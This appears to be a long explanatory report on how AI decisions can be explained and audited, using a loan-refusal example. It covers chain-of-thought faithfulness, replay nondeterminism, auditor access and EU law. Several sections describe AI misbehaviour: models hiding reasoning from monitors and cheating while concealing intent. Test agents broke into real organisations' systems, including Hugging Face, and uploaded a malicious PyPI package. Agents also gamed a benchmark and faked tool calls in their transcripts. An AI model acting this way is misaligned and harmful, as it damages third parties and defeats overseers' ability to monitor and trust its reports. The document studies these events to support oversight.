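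Researchers can check whether a sentence in a model's chain of thought affected the outcome. They stop the chain of thought just before the sentence, have the model finish it 100 times, and count the answers. They then do the same from just after the sentence. If a lender's model refuses the applicant in 40 of the first 100 runs and 85 of the second 100, the sentence raised the chance of refusal by 45 percentage points. Google DeepMind's team describes experiments of this kind but warns that the new continuations often follow a completely different line of reasoning, which makes precise comparisons difficult. The method also does not measure influences that the model never wrote down.

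Sometimes a model's answer does not follow from its reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a failure in Opus 4.6 that they call "answer thrashing". In one case the model repeatedly calculated the correct answer, 24, in its written reasoning but kept giving 48 instead. The researchers suspected that it had memorised mathematics problems with wrong answers.

The argument from difficulty is little help to the loan applicant, because turning someone down over an employment gap takes so few steps that a model could do it without writing anything about the gap. A long chain of thought might accurately record how the model calculated the applicant's debt ratio and still omit the fact that changed the decision. Written reasoning is more likely to reveal a complicated plan, such as a scheme to alter several records without being noticed, than a simple prejudice.

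### Reasoning that no longer needs writing down

Models can do a growing range of tasks without writing out their reasoning. Researchers at AISI measured this with mathematics problems that models had to solve without any written working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but even a rough increase of this size means that models can make many everyday decisions without writing out any of the reasoning.

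Models are also gaining control over what their reasoning contains. OpenAI gave models ordinary exam questions and an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra who was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything except the question. Astra's chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, but it answered correctly.

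That question required only a recalled fact, so it does not contradict the argument about hard tasks. AISI found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but struggle to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. The models in these tests were following explicit instructions, and 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

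Training can also make the text less informative. If a developer penalises reasoning that mentions cheating, a model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not mentioning it. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks with such a penalty, and it learned to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat. Leaving the chain of thought out of the grading avoids this direct pressure, but may not be enough. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant pressure of this kind affected Astra, yet the model's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, alongside its ability to work silently. OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

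A change in design could remove the written evidence altogether. Google DeepMind's team expects the field will probably move to models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, because numbers can hold much more information. Researchers would then need a way to translate the reasoning back into language, and such translations are hard to check.

AISI sees the decline as part of a wider trend. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. OpenAI warns that if future models show similar declines, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current systems could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

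For now, a developer can recover some of the lost evidence by having a model reason at greater length, since OpenAI's monitors generally did better with longer chains. The 2025 finding that unfaithful explanations were longer than faithful ones need not contradict this, because that study compared explanations written at whatever length the model chose, while OpenAI compared different settings for how much a model should reason. A longer chain gives a monitor more material, but it may still omit the decisive influence.

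### Can a model observe its own states?

An explanation would deserve more trust if the model could observe the internal states that produced its answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested this ability. Lindsey first recorded the activation pattern for a concept, for example by subtracting a model's activations on ordinary text from those on the same text in capitals. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts, added the pattern to its activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. In the example with capitals, the model reported a thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything on the subject, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own text.

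Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and correctly named the injected concept in only about 20% of trials, even at the layer and strength that worked best. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. It missed weak patterns, and overly strong ones made its output confused. This success rate shows that some self-observation is possible, but it is far too low for an auditor to rely on. Naming a concept that is present is also easier than identifying which of many concepts decided an answer.

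Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model could tell its own choices from someone else's. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Normally the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations that came before the word, the model more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for writing it. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer evidently drew on its earlier internal states, even though the reason it gave was made up.

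## Logs, replays and incident investigations

The reasons a model gives for a decision may be made up, so an investigator has to start from what the software around it recorded at the time. Suppose a lender's AI agent fetched an applicant's credit report in March, summarised it and refused the loan, and the applicant complains in November. The investigator's findings will depend on what the lender stored in March.

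### What a log has to hold

An investigator would need the following items to reconstruct the refusal, whatever the law obliges the lender to keep.

| Stored item | What it helps an investigator decide |
|---|---|
| Model version, as an identifier computed from the weights | Whether the model under examination is the one that refused the applicant |
| Full prompt, including the system prompt and earlier messages | Whether the model had the 40% rule in front of it, and what happens when one sentence changes |
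| Retrieved text | Whether the credit report was about the right person, and whether it contained a hidden instruction |
| Tool calls and results, with times | What the agent did and in what order, and whether an error came from a tool or from the model |
| Sampling settings, including the random seed | Whether refusal was the model's usual answer or an unlucky draw |
| Hardware and software versions | Whether a replay ought to match exactly |
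| Permissions | Whether the agent exceeded its authority, or the lender gave it too much |
| Human approvals, with what the approver saw | Whether a person made the decision or only clicked to confirm it |

One missing item can make the others much less useful. If the lender kept only the web address of the credit report, and the credit bureau has since corrected the report, a replay would use a different document. If the lender kept the tool calls but not the permissions, an investigator could see that the agent sent the refusal letter by itself, but not whether anyone had authorised it to.

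Even a complete log does not establish what caused the decision. Only rerunning the model without the sentence about eight months without work can show what it would have answered. The log also does not identify the training documents that influenced the answer. It rarely includes the activations because there are so many of them, but anyone with the same weights and input can recompute them. It covers only the channels that somebody thought to record.

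### Why a replay can give a different answer

Temperature is the setting that controls random choice. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, but the same prompt often still produces different answers because computers round the numbers in their calculations.

A computer stores a model's numbers to a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose the computer keeps three significant digits, and the model's score for "refuse" is the sum of 1000 and seven 4s. One processor core, adding from left to right, gets 1004, rounds it to 1000, and does the same at every later step. Two cores that take four numbers each get 1000 and 16, which add up to 1016 and round to 1020:

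one core: 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 → 1000

two cores: (1000 + 4 + 4 + 4) + (4 + 4 + 4 + 4) → 1000 + 16 → 1020

The exact total is 1028. If the score for "approve" is 1010, the applicant gets the loan in the first case and is refused in the second. Real systems keep more digits, so the differences are far smaller, but they can still change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text and the answers diverge.

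The order of the additions depends on how many other customers' requests the server is processing in the same batch. Each core can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but this would leave some cores idle when the batch is small, so the software then splits each sum among several cores. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) identifies this as the main reason replays differ, and rejects the common explanation that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. The server would repeat its results if it were given exactly the same batch, but the lender cannot log the other customers' requests because it cannot see them.

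Thinking Machines gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

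The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, even if that leaves some cores idle. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller Qwen model, generating 1,000 short answers took 55 seconds instead of 26. Some improvements cut this to 42 seconds, about 60% slower than the original. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of a similar mode in SGLang, a program for running models. Over 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in a single test, while the new mode always produced just one. Different hardware or software versions can still change the result.

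Unless the lender's provider was using such a mode in March, a replay that differs from the log does not show that anyone altered the log. The investigator can run the file 100 times and count the refusals. If the model refuses 97 times, the refusal in March is unsurprising. If it refuses 3 times, the applicant may have been unlucky, or the replay may differ from the original set-up in a way the log didn't record.

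### What provable inference would certify

A lender might also produce a false log, such as one attributing the refusal to a well-tested model when a cheaper one made it. Provable inference is meant to prevent this. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short code computed from them that would almost certainly change if any weight changed. With each answer, the provider issues a cryptographic proof that the committed weights produced that output from that input. An auditor can check the proof without repeating the calculation and, in some versions, without seeing the weights.

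The proof must specify how the computer rounds each number, since runs that nobody tampered with could otherwise give different results. Producing a proof has also taken far more computation than producing the answer, which makes the method hard to use with large models.

Even a valid proof would leave most of the applicant's questions open. It would not show that the input was true, so a file that recorded parental leave as unemployment would still produce a valid proof. It also would not show that the developer trained the weights according to its specification, or why the weights produced a refusal. Unless the scheme fixed the random choices in advance, a lender that wanted a refusal could run the file repeatedly and keep only the proof of a run that ended in one. For an agent, each proof covers one call to the model, not what the tools did between calls.

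### Anthropic's search through its transcripts

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data sets. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. It later acknowledged that until then it had generally checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had run.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which turned up three incidents within two days. In each, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional target's machine and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. The two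 organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

The review relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and it missed some. In August, while preparing material for the evaluation organisation METR, staff found another set in which the models had internet access. This set contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's system in January 2026.

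Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that the first stage flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding the four known incidents again is some reassurance that the search works, but four cases are a small test of a search this large. It would miss an incident that left none of the signs the first stage looked for, or one that seemed harmless to Claude.

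### How the diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It withdrew that diagnosis in a longer assessment, which *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) dates to September 9. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It instead blamed recklessness in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

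Some of the evidence for bias came from showing each tool result from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, this conclusion appeared clearly in the model's reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also edited the transcripts and had the models continue from chosen points, a method they call resampling. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan, they added signs that the systems were real. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked because it believed, as it said, that it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. The belief still had some effect, because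 when a line of output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

An instruction to stay within the scope of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity gave it a kind of momentum.

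Resampling gave a different explanation for why Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made no real difference. The model continued to engage the site in 67% of runs, compared with 69% without the record. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, nearly all of it limited to reading data, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 already knew the company was real, so its behavior depended on whether it thought it had permission.

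The third model, an internal research model, had recognised a real company and stopped. In July, Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that newer models behave better. When the researchers reran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten turns in only 5.5% of runs, so the original transcript, though accurate, had recorded an unusual outcome.

The written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a model that reads transcripts after the fact. Mythos 5's reasoning included the claim that its environment was simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read this reasoning and about 50% when the researchers removed it. An investigator may therefore want to read the actions in a log before the explanations.

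### How strong the evidence was

The misconfiguration is the best-established cause, since Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The claims about the models' behaviour rest on comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts, which are good evidence about what changes the models' actions. However, the edited transcripts still contained the models' earlier misbehaviour, which may have encouraged more. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the tool results.

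Evidence from inside the models was weaker. Mythos 5 referred to a simulation in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of these, text readouts of its activations suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic does not consider this decisive, because such readouts can contain confabulations.

Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is surprising, because taking the chain of thought at face value had led to the wrong diagnosis in July. The answers to follow-up questions also changed with how the question was framed. Mythos 5 normally acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read.

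Anthropic found no single root cause in training. Its best lead concerns training tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish. It had early versions of these tasks but left them out of the final Mythos 5, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. It later took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it with more of these tasks. In simulated tests, this copy's reasoning averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The comparison supports the view that such training reduces biased reasoning, but it cannot establish that leaving it out caused the upload to PyPI.

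### Records that agents could alter

The break-in at Hugging Face was harder to reconstruct because it involved far more agents, some of which tampered with the evidence. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI on terms that allowed the company to redact their findings. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages through a shared software repository. They were taking a hacking benchmark, and many had tasks they could not complete as intended. About 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the benchmark was scored so that they could cheat.

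The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They often could not explain an agent's actions from its own prompt, because other agents were giving it work. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. The investigators therefore had to match messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

The transcripts did not give a time for each action, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Many transcripts also had gaps, partly because resets of the agents' computing environments had wiped recent activity. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity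 on the message board.

Some of what remained was false because the agents had developed ways to run one command while appearing to run another. They did this because they wrongly believed that the benchmark would check their transcripts for cheating. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain faked tool calls. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind and could not rule out subtler ones. A lender could reduce this risk by recording tool calls on a separate machine that its agents cannot reach.

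The investigators could not read everything themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 of computing credits. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol agents had also made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed.

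Nearly all the other agents ran on an internal prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the incident, so METR could not edit a transcript and rerun the model as Anthropic had done. METR's account of why the agents joined the attack therefore depends largely on what the agents wrote in their reasoning and messages. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

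### Agents of unknown origin

OpenAI and Anthropic knew whose agents they were investigating, but Transluce's *Research* page lists incidents on the public internet in which Transluce could identify neither the model nor the operator. In one incident, agents used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner and answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. One agent split its code across 42 web addresses. In another incident, what may have been agents searched five archives of historical newspapers through urlquery, a public service for scanning web addresses.

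Traces like these can show what an agent did and sometimes suggest what it was trying to do. An investigator who cannot identify the operator has no prompt, permissions or chain of thought to examine, and nobody to hold responsible. The investigator also needs to know which model was used to rerun it and find out which instruction caused the behavior.

### Structured decision records

Ordinary logs record events, so an investigator has to work out afterwards what the agent was claiming and on what grounds. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes that agents write this down in a standard form before they act. Each record would include the claim, the kind of reasoning it needs, the evidence offered, the tests it passed or failed, what is missing and the verdict. The system would block any lasting change, such as saving a memory or approving a plan, that had no record.

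In one example, an agent plans a flood rescue. A model predicts with high confidence that a route will work, but other scores show that the prediction has little support. The agent therefore records a hold on the plan and a request for a drone observation. It then adds a correction without erasing the original claim and approves a different route. A lender's agent might similarly record that it did not know the reason for an employment gap, and wait for an answer before deciding whether to refuse the loan.

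Chang and Chang compare the record to a flight recorder, which lets investigators analyse an accident but does not fly the aircraft. They do not claim that the record improves a model's reasoning, and its scores measure only compliance with a stated policy. The flood example is an illustration, and they leave a full test to future work.

A record can follow every rule of a standard format and still be false. If a language model fills in the fields, the record is another explanation by the model of its own decision. But the lender would have committed to a specific reason before the refusal, and an auditor could then test that reason.

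## Who holds the evidence and who may see it

An auditor has to run the model again to test the reason that a lender's agent recorded, but the lender probably doesn't own the model. It may have bought the whole system from a software vendor that rents the model from its developer. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot's November 2026 analysis of EU law, describes such decisions as chains that cross several organisations. The organisation that has to explain the decision often does not hold the evidence it needs.

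### One refusal, five kinds of organisation

Suppose the vendor's software added a credit report to the applicant's file, sent the file to a model on a cloud company's servers, and used the model's risk score to refuse the application. Five kinds of organisation would hold evidence about the refusal.

| Organisation | Evidence it holds | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Data suppliers: the credit bureau, and firms that sold training text or ratings to the developer | The history of corrections to the credit report; the origin of the text and the instructions to raters | The bureau's scoring formula; the sources of the text |
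| Model developer | Weights, training data, training records and internal test results | Nearly all of it, often including the model's full chain of thought |
| Cloud host | Hardware and software versions, and which requests the server processed together | Anything that concerns other customers |
| Software vendor | System prompt, retrieval rules, the score above which the software refuses, and any fine-tuning data | The prompt and the limit, as trade secrets |
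| Lender | The application, the refusal, staff approvals and past decisions | Other applicants' files, and its own lending policy |

On its own, the lender can do little more than run the file through the vendor's software again. Suppose the model gave the applicant a risk score of 62 in March, when the software refused anyone above 60, and the vendor had raised the limit to 65 by November. In November the lender deletes the sentence about eight months without work, gets an approval, and concludes that the employment gap caused the refusal. But the original file would now be approved too, so the test doesn't show why the applicant was refused in March. The lender also can't tell whether the vendor changed the limit or the developer changed the model.

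Better records would prevent this mistake, but Piernot notes that companies often log only an AI service's inputs and outputs. Their logs leave out most of what an investigator needs, including the model version and the thresholds. Responsibility for updates and fine-tuning may lie with different organisations, or with no single one.

A lender's contract could require the vendor to keep fuller records and rerun old decisions on request, but the vendor can promise only what its own suppliers allow. If the developer has withdrawn the March model, nobody else can run it unless the developer published the weights.

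### What each level of access makes possible

An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs can still trace a decision to its input by deleting sentences, searching for counterfactuals or comparing thousands of applicants. The number of runs needed depends on what the service returns. If it returns the probability of the word "refuse", one run for each version of the file is enough. If it returns only the word, the auditor has to estimate the probability from repeated runs, with a margin of error of roughly 1/√n after n runs. Getting within five percentage points takes about 400 runs per version, so testing every sentence of a 20-sentence file takes about 8,400 runs, covering the original and 20 versions with one sentence deleted from each.

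With the weights and activations, the auditor can also build attribution graphs, suppress features and translate activations into text. Another advantage of a private copy of the weights is that nobody can change it between March and November. But the copy does not show where a tendency to penalise employment gaps came from. To find that out, the auditor needs the training data and the developer's internal documents, such as drafts of the specification, instructions to raters and logs of training runs. In Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment, three of the four teams found the objective, and only those three could search the training data.

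The best-known case for wider access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper and colleagues. They argue that auditors limited to outputs mainly find the failures they think to look for. Gradients show which changes to an input would move the output most, so an auditor with them can search systematically for rare failures. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model does not normally display. An auditor without inside access also struggles to examine the parts of a system separately, which is the lender's problem with the score and the limit.

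Casper and colleagues call access to documents, code, data and internal test results "outside-the-box" access and argue that it helps auditors decide what to test. They also want audit reports to state what access the auditors had, because "we found no problem" means much less if the auditors saw only outputs.

Their argument is persuasive for rare or concealed behaviour, but more access does not guarantee a better account of a single decision. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, for example, tools for reading activations did not improve predictions of which prompt edits would change a behaviour. An applicant who wants to know whether one sentence changed the result would learn more from a rerun of the complete March system than from a copy of the model's weights.

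### Why developers limit access

Developers of leading models keep the origins of their data secret for economic and proprietary reasons, according to Hohensinner and colleagues. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

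Weights carry a particular risk because whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Every outsider with access also gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes METR's own precautions, which include six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name.

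Privacy limits access too. Training data contains personal information, transcripts contain users' conversations, and comparing the applicant with previous borrowers would require those borrowers' files.

These reasons do not apply equally to all the evidence. The risk of theft justifies keeping the weights on the developer's own machines, but not withholding the version number of the model used to refuse someone. The vendor has a more plausible reason to hide its limit of 60, since a rival could copy it and applicants could tailor their files to it. But the vendor could still tell this applicant that the score exceeded the limit by two points.

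### What developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and what happens after a model's release. These gaps make it harder for an applicant to trace a decision to the model's training data or connect it to a pattern across many users.

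The two averages are not directly comparable because the 2025 edition changed the criteria and added companies, including DeepSeek and xAI. But some individual scores fell a long way. Meta's dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

Companies' scores also vary widely around the average. Stanford University (2025) describes three groups of companies, scoring around 75, 35 and 15, with IBM in first place. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, shows that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses did much better than the other nine. They earned about five times as many points on "upstream" matters (the resources that go into a model). A lender could therefore get more of the evidence it needs by choosing its supplier carefully. However, the scores are a year old and cover models that developers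 have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for these summaries in July 2025. Developers use it to name the large public data sets they used and the internet domains that supplied the most scraped text, and to say whether they trained on users' data or on text from other models. They can describe licensed collections in general terms.

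Developers filling in the template report the amount of text only as one of three ranges, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 gives that range, so the model could have been trained on 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion. An applicant's expert might learn from such a summary that a developer had scraped a forum about personal finance, but not whether the training data included a particular page linking career breaks to default. Even a complete list of pages would not be enough for training-data attribution, which also requires the text itself and access to the model.

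### What outside reviewers have been allowed to see

Selected outsiders see much more than the public does. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and those models' raw chains of thought for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR listed what a proper investigation of such incidents would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list. Investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They should also be able to search the training data for similar incidents and, ideally, measure the effect of removing parts of that data. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

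OpenAI granted considerably less access. It originally planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days. Their work covered seven questions and a period that OpenAI had chosen. Earlier incidents during training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure were out of scope. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report to OpenAI, but the company allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, so they had to paraphrase others.

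METR's staff knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledge that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Other reviewers who depend on a company's permission face the same pressure, and most readers cannot tell how much it changed a report.

Anthropic's agreement with METR on its own four break-ins is broader than OpenAI's. According to Anthropic, METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. With the additional transcripts, METR can check whether the behaviour was unusual, which OpenAI's terms did not allow. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

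In October 2026, Anthropic also began giving METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six people, with company hardware and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. METR's next report showed that the right to publish conclusions does not extend to the evidence behind them.

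### An assessment without most of its evidence

That report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It shows how outside assessors can have deep access even when little is published, though it does not trace an individual decision. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

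Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is a benchmark index on which progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different choices of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Outsiders can check these figures but not the redacted evidence that METR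 relied on most. The redactions matter more because METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

This was a change from a year earlier, when METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and found that, on balance, the reasons Anthropic had given publicly justified the redactions.

Still, without the reviewers' access, nobody outside Anthropic would have known how much less certain the company was in the private version of its risk report than in the public one. The public version, from August 2026, acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it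 seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Proposals for wider access

Developers can protect weights and data by bringing the auditor to them. Casper and colleagues propose secure rooms on the developer's premises, and software that lets an auditor run experiments on a model's activations without being able to copy its weights. These measures address much of the concern about theft, but they are slow and the developer can watch what the auditor tries. They also work only if the developer prepares the right material. The investigators at OpenAI, for example, had to return twice for better data.

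Embedded evaluators have more time to learn what to ask for. Anthropic says it wants them to understand its systems as well as the company does, and that they should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. But a team that works inside a company for months may come to see things as the company's staff do, and the company can end the arrangement. Few people have the necessary expertise, and an evaluator who spends months at one developer is unavailable to the others.

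A public authority can compel access to evidence, so its review need not depend on the developer's goodwill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the assessment but recommends that Congress subpoena the full version. The EU's AI Office already has powers to demand access to general-purpose models. An authority using such powers needs secure systems for what it collects and staff who can run the experiments. It may also have to keep its findings confidential, and the public would then have to rely on its judgement instead of METR's.

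*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) objects to that reliance. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that the science of measuring whether AI systems might escape human control is too immature for auditing in the usual sense. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for testing them. In Cotra's view, safety standards can develop only if many researchers can examine the evidence and argue about it. This is a strong reason to publish methods and results, but publishing details about training still has commercial and security drawbacks.

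The loan case needs less disclosure than a judgement about catastrophic risk. The vendor and developer could keep a working copy of the March system and rerun it with changes chosen by the applicant's expert, such as removing the sentence about employment. The expert would see the results but not the weights, the prompt or anyone else's file. The developer would have to store old versions and pay for the runs, and the vendor would have to limit the number of runs so that nobody could reconstruct its scoring rule from the results. The expert would also need assurance that the system they were testing was the one from March. A published commitment to the weights could provide this for the model but not for the vendor's software.

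## What the law requires to be explained

If the lender's suppliers decline to rerun the March system, the applicant has to rely on whatever explanation the law requires someone to give. The leading European Union judgment on what must be explained arose from the refusal of something much smaller than a loan.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of poor credit, relying on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because it had not given CK "meaningful information about the logic involved" or a sufficient reason for withholding it. According to heise online's *ECJ*, the agency still disclosed nothing more and pointed to the data it had already released,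 which showed very good creditworthiness. CK then went to a court in Vienna, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the agency had to do.

In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court ruled that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data in an automated decision. A leaflet on how credit scoring generally works would therefore not be enough. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, sets out the Court's reasoning. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to information about the "logic" of an automated decision. The wording varies between languages, and the Court took "logic" to cover all relevant information about the procedure and principles used to get from personal data to a result. It also considered the purpose of the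 right, since people need to know how a decision was made before they can express their point of view on it and contest it, as Article 22(3) allows.

Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because a complex formula or a description of every step is neither concise nor intelligible to the person affected. A lender therefore does not have to give an applicant billions of model weights.

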